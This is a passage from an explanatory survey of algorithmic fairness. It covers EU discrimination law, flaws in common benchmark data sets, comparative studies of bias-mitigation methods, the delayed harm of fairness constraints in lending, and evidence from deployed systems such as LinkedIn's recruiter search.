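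Using a protected attribute to adjust outputs may be direct discrimination, which EU law permits only in narrow circumstances, such as positive action to compensate for disadvantage. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for individual men. A fixed threshold for each group allows no such exceptions and can favour people with lower scores, so it would be difficult to defend in hiring.

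An institution that cannot use the protected attribute at decision time can still use it to design a rule. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) sets out how the theory of group thresholds extends to this case. But such a rule is open to Lipton and colleagues' objection to discriminating by proxy.

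## How the mitigation methods compare in tests

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on reducing unfairness in classifiers. The experiments in such papers rely on very few data sets. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) lists the data sets used to test 33 prominent methods, and 32 of the methods were tested on Adult, a data set of census records.

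| Data set | People | Outcome to predict | Methods tested on it, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | 32 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | 15 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | New arrest within two years | 9 |
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion of firefighters | 2 |

### Flaws in the data sets

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documented the problems with the first three datasets. German Credit dates from 1973 to 1975 and includes only people who got a loan, so it has the selective labels problem. It also doesn't reveal a borrower's sex, because one code covers single men as well as women who were married, divorced or separated. Researchers kept using sex as the protected attribute for years after a corrected description of the dataset appeared in 2019. In COMPAS, the outcome is rearrest, so unequal policing can distort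 both the training data and the test.

The Ricci dataset comes from the promotion dispute in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. It labels anyone with a combined exam score of at least 70 as promoted, so a model given the score can predict the label exactly. The dataset is also so small that, with a third of it held out for testing, one changed prediction moves accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points.

Adult's main flaw is its income threshold. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data to a 1994 survey and found that the threshold, $50,000, was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th for black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is therefore right almost 90% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression is 85% accurate on the whole dataset and 93% accurate for women, although models more often do worse for disadvantaged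 groups.

Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with people's actual incomes and varied the income threshold between $6,000 and $70,000. When they applied learned representations, the reductions approach and group-specific decision thresholds, reaching statistical parity reduced accuracy much more at an income threshold near $25,000, which was close to the median income, than at one near $50,000. The small losses of accuracy that some papers report on Adult may therefore be partly due to its $50,000 threshold.

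"Retiring Adult" introduced five prediction tasks, based on a larger census survey, to replace the UCI Adult dataset. The income task alone has 1.66 million records. On these data, the effect of the same mitigation method varied greatly from state to state, and a model trained in one state could be more or less fair when applied in another.

### Side-by-side comparisons

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) tested four of the early methods on all four data sets. The methods were the paired naive Bayes models, the repair of features, the penalty on mutual information and the covariance constraint. They trained each method on a random two-thirds of the data, tested it on the rest, and did this ten times. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every data set.

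The same method also gave quite different results from one random split to the next. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the covariance constraint offered perhaps the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice. Data preparation mattered too. After the features were repaired, support vector machines, a type of classifier, were consistently more accurate when race was recorded as white or non-white instead of in several categories. Results based on one split and one way of coding race may therefore be due to luck. The study's German Credit results are also flawed because they use sex, which cannot be determined from that file.

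In a larger comparison, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, counting different settings of the same method separately. They applied the methods to eight tasks and seven kinds of model, running each combination 50 times. Predictive performance measures fell significantly in 53% of cases, and fairness measures improved significantly in only 46%. Both got worse in 25% of cases.

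Chen and colleagues judged the trade-offs against a deliberately crude benchmark, which replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the more common outcome. Replacing more predictions narrows the gap between groups but lowers accuracy. A method is worth using only if it loses less performance than the benchmark for the same gain in fairness. Reweighing either met this standard or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases. One version of Pleiss and colleagues' calibrated correction did so in only 13%. Learned representations improved fairness most often (71% of cases), but caused a large drop in performance in 89%.

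### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier studies had compared group thresholds with other methods unfairly in two ways. Researchers usually set the thresholds to make error rates exactly equal across groups, while the other methods left a gap. The other methods also often started from a different underlying model, so a better result might come from better scores rather than the fairness method.

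"Unprocessing" addresses the second problem. It involves taking a model trained to be fair and choosing a new threshold for each group to maximize accuracy, with no fairness constraint. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary model | 80% | 20 points |
| A, with thresholds for exactly equal error rates | 74% | 0 |
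| B, a model trained to be fair | 77% | 5 points |
| B, unprocessed | 79% | 18 points |
| A, with thresholds that allow a five-point gap | 78% | 5 points |

Unprocessing shows that A has better scores than B, and A is also more accurate at the same five-point gap, although B seems to beat group thresholds by three percentage points in a comparison of the second and third rows.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six data sets, leaving out COMPAS and German Credit because of their flaws. In each test, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to allow different gaps. At every allowed gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need to decide cases at random, as a limit of five points did in one of their examples.

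This study is the strongest evidence for post-processing, but the other methods can still help. On three of the five main census tasks, the best underlying scores came from a model trained with a pre-processing or in-processing method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may score better because they use more computing power, since one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. The study covers only equal error rates and data in tables, not images or text, and it didn't include adversarial training or the covariance constraint. The method that did best also needs to know each person's group at decision time, which the law may forbid.

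### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent benchmark is by Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*. They tested seven methods on 44 data sets, with 136 combinations of data and protected attributes, and trained 5,440 models. The methods' rankings were unstable, and none consistently ranked first. Many of the corrections changed a model's measured fairness or performance by no more than 0.01. The effect of every method was partly predictable from how easily the protected attribute could be inferred from the other features.

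These results agree with the earlier finding that no method is best in every case, but they don't test Cruz and Hardt's claim. Simson and colleagues applied group thresholds to scores from logistic regression, not to the best scores available, and compared finished models without first matching the remaining gaps between groups.

Narrower studies mostly favour post-processing. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found it the most reliable approach for models trained on synthetic data designed to protect privacy. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), group thresholds applied to a simple model clearly beat one in-processing method on Adult. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports the opposite on the same data, with 83.3% accuracy for its own in-processing method, 80.3% for a post-processing method, and similar gaps in error rates. The in-processing method also had a higher AUC (0.90 against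 0.84), so better underlying scores may explain some of its advantage. Unprocessing would help to settle this.

Whether a correction helps also depends on how unfair the model was to begin with. Narla applied group thresholds to 18 models, 14 with a large gap in selection rates (over 20 points) and four with a small one (under five). The gap narrowed in nine of the 14 but widened in three of the four. Tiny groups caused most of the failures among the 14. The COMPAS test data, for example, included only one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14.

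Two other studies compared methods on tabular data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that, with eight methods, gains for one group came with losses for another, which supports the complaint about levelling down. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional methods consistently beat newer ones that prompt a large language model to make predictions.

### Is the loss of accuracy real?

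All these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would make good employees, but a prejudiced manager has rated 20 of the good women as failures.

| Model | Men hired | Women hired | Accuracy against the ratings | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the manager | 60 | 40 | 100% | 90% |
| Hires everyone who would do well | 60 | 60 | 90% | 100% |

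Measured against the manager's ratings, equal hiring rates seem to reduce accuracy by ten percentage points. They actually raise it by ten, because the 20 extra women hired would do well. But if the ratings are right and only 40 of the women would do well, hiring the extra 20 is a mistake and the loss of accuracy is real. The test gives the same figures in both cases, so it can't show whether the ratings are right.

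If the labels are correct, a fairness constraint can't improve on the most accurate model possible, because it only rules out models. But actual models are seldom the best possible, and some of Cruz and Hardt's constrained models were more accurate on new data than the ordinary ones. The trade-off between accuracy and fairness also depends on the fairness measure. Friedler and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise and fall with measures based on error rates, so the trade-off mainly concerned selection rates.

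Faulty data can also make mitigation look more successful than it is. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

### When a fair loan does harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to borrowers after the decision. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

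75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds.

Suppose a bank earns $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. Group 1 has 900 members, of whom 720 have a 90% chance of repaying and 180 have a 50% chance. Group 2 has 100 members, 20 with a 90% chance and 80 with a 50% chance. The table shows the most profitable way to meet each criterion.

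| Rule | Loans to group 1 | Loans to group 2 | Average change in group 2's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 720 | 20 | +10.5 |
| Statistical parity | 720 | 80 | −12 |
| Equal opportunity | 720 | 86 | −14 |

The bank would rather make risky loans to group 2 than turn away good customers in the much larger group 1. Group 2 gets more loans, but so many of them end in default that its average score falls.

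Liu and colleagues proved that either criterion can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A constraint can help when the bank refuses loans that would benefit borrowers on average, which here means loans to people with a repayment probability between 67% and 80%. It is also more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. The model covers only one round of lending and measures welfare only by credit scores, so it leaves out what people do with the money. It still shows that an institution should estimate the effects of a constraint before adopting it.

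### The institution around the model

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that correcting a model may not make decisions fair, because fairness is a property of the whole institution that uses it. In the parole example, the model wrongly flags 40% of the women who would succeed and 40% of the men who would. If the board overrules half of these predictions for women and none for men, it detains 20% of these women and 40% of these men, even though the model satisfies equalized odds.

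Developers can go wrong by moving a tool to a setting with different needs, treating a disputed moral idea as if a formula could settle it, or overlooking how people change their behaviour once a tool is in use. They may also never ask whether the institution should use a model at all.

Defenders of formal methods can reply that models could include more of the institution, as when Liu and colleagues added borrowers' later scores and Ensign and colleagues added police patrols. Measuring a model can also expose an institution's mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, found that a health programme was selecting patients by cost. Two of the critics, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, have developed and tested correction methods. The reply is convincing for measurable effects, such as how often a board overrules its model. It doesn't answer whether to use a model at all, since every method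 in these comparisons starts from the decision to use one.

### Evidence from systems in use

There is much less evidence from working systems than from benchmarks. The best-known positive case is LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a method that reorders the results so that the mix of men and women near the top reflects the mix among qualified candidates. In a live experiment, nearly three times as many searches had representative results, with no significant effect on the company's business measures. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of the tool. The experiment shows that a correction can work at scale, but it did not measure who got jobs.

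Other studies test methods in conditions close to real use. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six post-processing methods on a copy of a commercial system that warns a large Canadian college about struggling students. A college that buys such a system can adjust its outputs but can't retrain it, and the study found that this leaves little room to intervene. The methods also relied on guesses about which students were at a disadvantage. The exact error rates measured on the copy may not hold for the vendor's system.

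Narla tested a method that monitors fairness after a model's release by adding up small excesses in the gap between groups until the total triggers an alert. It flagged nine of 21 corrected models almost at once, because their gaps had never fallen below ten points. It also flagged five models whose gaps widened later, but Narla had simulated the widening.
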